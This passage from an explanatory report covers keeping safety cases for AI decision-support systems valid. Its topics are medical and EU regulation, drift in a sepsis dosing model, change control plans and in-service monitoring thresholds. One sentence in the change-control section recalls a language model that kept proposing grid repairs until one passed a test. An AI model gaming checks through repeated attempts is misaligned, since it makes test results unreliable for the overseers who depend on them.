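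The research programme has three overlapping phases, lasting one to two years, one to five years and three to ten years. Adelard assigns AI in control rooms to the last phase, and in March 2026 it judged that the industry was still early in the first. It says the pace will depend on how much the industry wants to use AI and how fast the research progresses.

### Health

Medical device rules developed around products that change little after approval. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, gave hip replacements and stethoscopes as examples. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations a year later.

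According to the official announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation if it performed well with real patients. The Commission also recommends monitoring products throughout their working life, letting the public search for safety incidents, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers.

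For a sepsis recommender, a learner stage could supply evidence that old records cannot, because doctors would act on the advice and the hospital would see what happened. Supervision would affect the results, as the safety officer would in the proposed air traffic trial, so the MHRA would need to see how the system performs as supervision is reduced before granting full authorisation.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, based on the manufacturer's own declaration, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks. The Commission also wants contracts to set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital must each provide, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility after installation. This matters to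 any assurance case that relies on doctors to catch bad advice, since a manufacturer can claim that doctors will check the advice even though it has no control over staffing.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but the law has not changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has chosen ten priorities for the next year and the details of many reforms are not yet settled.

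### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include safety components of critical infrastructure and of certain products. Software that recommends switching actions on a power grid could fall into the first group if it serves as a safety component, and a sepsis recommender could fall into the second as a medical device.

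Three of the duties directly affect recommendations. Developers must write technical documentation before they sell the system. The system must automatically log events throughout its life. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

These duties would support a safety case but do not replace one. The logging duty does not specify every field a dosing system should store, so a compliant log might still lack something investigators need, such as the other doses the model evaluated. The oversight duty concerns what the design allows people to do, but sets no minimum for how often they must catch bad advice.

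Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must already support staff in learning about AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

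Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems for public authorities have separate rules. A supplier might therefore avoid updating an older model to escape the new duties, even if the update would benefit patients.

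For some products, the EU puts the AI requirements into existing sector laws. Machinery moved to this arrangement in July (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Aviation has a similar one, so a clearance agent in the EU would mainly have to meet aviation rules. In non-binding guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency classed software that helps a person choose an action as the lowest of three levels of AI, but still asked developers to define the operating domain, justify the data and training, and design the system around its users. The agent in the Turing Institute's case study would work in British airspace, where the Civil Aviation Authority makes the decision.

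### Setting goals or prescribing steps

British safety law mostly sets goals, and the company has to show that its chosen method meets them. ONR argues that this suits AI better than detailed rules, because rules often have to wait for standards to mature. The AI Act's timetable supports this, since Legal 500 reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. But ONR was assessing its own framework, and few nuclear uses of AI exist to test its conclusion.

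Prescribed steps let a small developer find out what is enough before spending money and let regulators compare products, advantages that a large nuclear company may not notice. Data Protection Report notes that once the EU publishes its standards, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. Where the law sets goals instead, every company has to devise its own argument and every inspector has to judge it. Adelard lists scarce experts and a lack of agreement on good practice among the possible obstacles.

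People can complete every prescribed step without making the system safe. Adler and Klaes pointed out that, for machine learning, researchers have not yet established how much each step reduces the risk.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Goal-setting regulators rely on recognised good practice, and the AI Act states many duties in general terms. The EU has also stopped requiring companies to follow an official template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Regulators could therefore set fixed rules for some parts of a case and goals for others. Record-keeping suits fixed rules, because every investigator needs the inputs, the version and the output, and an inspector can check for them without understanding the model. Evidence that doctors will catch bad advice depends too much on the ward for one rule to fit every hospital.

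### How a frozen model goes out of date

The surroundings of a frozen model still change, and engineers call the resulting change in its performance "drift". In the earlier comparison, the model gave poor advice to 1% of ordinary patients and 21% of unusual ones, while doctors made poor decisions for 3% and 5%. Suppose the hospital opens a new specialist unit and the share of unusual patients rises from 5% to 15%.

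| | Unusual patients | Model's poor recommendations | Doctors' poor decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the team tested the model | 5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| After the new unit opens | 15% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The model treats each kind of patient exactly as before, yet its rate of poor advice has doubled and it is now worse than the doctors. If s is the share of unusual patients, the two are equal when

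1% + 20% × s = 3% + 2% × s

which gives s = 11%. The hospital can therefore work out in advance how far its mix of patients can change before the main argument for using the model fails.

Equipment can cause drift too. Suppose new monitors read blood pressure five points too high, and the model uses the earlier rule, dose = 0.02 × (70 − pressure). A patient whose real pressure is 50 appears to have a pressure of 55 and gets a recommended dose of 0.30 instead of 0.40. Both pressures are possible in a patient with sepsis, so a check that flags only impossible values will miss the error.

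Medical knowledge also changes. If a new trial found that patients do better with earlier vasopressors, a model trained on older records would keep recommending the old practice. Its inputs would look the same, and it would still agree with the records its developers used to test it.

### Adding operating evidence to the case

Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, build on a structure with three separate arguments. The risk argument explains how the design controls the hazards. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as how the team looked for hazards. The conformance argument covers standards and regulations. The paper adds a fourth, operational argument for everything that depends on what people do once the system is in use.

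Markers called operational claim points connect the design case to separate arguments about how the system is used. For example, the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe "for routine use" holds only if patients use the pump as the designers intended, so a marker on the definition of routine use leads to a separate argument. In hospital, procedures define routine use and audits check that staff follow them. At home, the evidence is training and follow-up, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established patients.

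A second marker is attached to the list of hazards, where the designers need a confidence argument that they found the foreseeable hazards and an operational argument that staff will notice any new ones.

Other researchers conclude that safety cases are the wrong tool for daily operations, and prefer bow-tie diagrams because operators think in terms of rules and barriers. Fenn and colleagues agree that operators should not have to read the whole design case. But they object that a list of barriers does not explain how each barrier affects the risk, so managers cannot judge what happens if one weakens. For example, if a hospital cuts the night staff on a sepsis ward, the doctor remains on the diagram but has less time to check the advice.

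The method is still a proposal, and Fenn and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with designers and operators. They also plan to study how several operational measures could fail together. On a short-staffed night, for example, the doctor's check, the nurse's question and the senior colleague's second opinion could all be missing.

### Retraining and change plans

The obvious response to drift is to retrain the model on recent records. But a correction for one patient can change the dose for others, so retraining removes much of the evidence that the case relied on. ONR points out that not every change calls for complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate way of assessing the impact of each one. For a sepsis recommender, the assessment might look like this:

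| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Performance tests, and operator studies that used the old model's mistakes | Tests of the program that caps the dose |
| New blood pressure monitors | Comparison of old and new readings, and model tests with the new ones | Operator studies |
| Use on another ward | Tests on that ward's patients, and evidence on its staffing | Tests of the dose cap |
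| New screen layout | Operator studies | Performance tests of the model |

A team can sometimes save work by comparing versions. Suppose reviewers have judged 30,000 of the old model's recommendations, and the new model gives the same answer in all but 600 of those cases. The reviewers then need to judge only those 600. This doesn't work if the engineers used the same cases to train or choose the new version, because its results on them could overstate how well it does on new cases. It also doesn't work if the old cases no longer resemble the hospital's patients.

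Regulators can agree to some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that the plan include the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects, according to AHA's *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI*. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that Britain's Commission recommends a similar system.

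A plan for the sepsis recommender could allow the manufacturer to retrain it twice a year on new records from the same hospitals. The plan could exclude new drugs, new patient groups and any increase in the maximum dose, all of which would need a fresh review.

The plan also needs to guard against gradual decline. If each update may be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, four updates could take the rate of poor advice from 2% to 4% without breaking the rule. The manufacturer should therefore compare every version with the one the regulator first approved. Repeated attempts at the test are another risk, as with the language model that kept proposing grid repairs until one passed. The plan can limit the number of attempts and require new test cases for each.

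### Measurements that reopen the case

Keeping a case valid requires deciding in advance which measurements would put it in doubt. The thresholds below are invented, but each applies to a claim that the sepsis case would include.

| Claim in the case | Measurement in service | When to reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the tests | Monthly share of unusual patients | The share reaches 8%, before the model loses its advantage at 11% |
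| Blood pressure readings mean what they did in training | Average reading, and a log of equipment changes | The average moves by two points, or the hospital buys new monitors |
| Doctors have time to check the advice | Patients per doctor on each shift | Any shift exceeds the maximum in the case |
| Doctors catch unsafe advice | Planted errors in training sessions | The catch rate falls below the figure in the case |
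| Few recommendations are poor | Expert review of a random sample | The number of poor recommendations passes a set limit |

The last measurement is the most direct but can be slow. Suppose experts review 200 recommendations a month. At the original rate of 2%, they should find about four poor ones, and the hospital might reopen the case if they find eight or more. Chance alone would trigger this in about 5% of months. If the true rate doubled to 4%, one month's review would have only about a 55% chance of triggering it, and the hospital would need three months to have a 90% chance of noticing.

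The hospital would get an earlier warning by tracking its mix of patients. Among 200 patients, the number of unusual ones would rise from about 10 to about 30, and the hospital could count them in the first month without expert review. It would still need the reviews, because counting patients would not show whether medical opinion had changed.

The hospital can sometimes reopen the case without switching the system off. It could withhold advice for unusual patients, require a second doctor to approve large dose changes, or return to the supervised arrangement of the first months. The right response depends partly on how well the doctors can manage without the software. If they have relied on it for years, suddenly withdrawing it could also be dangerous, so the case should set out how the hospital would withdraw it and how often staff practise working without it.
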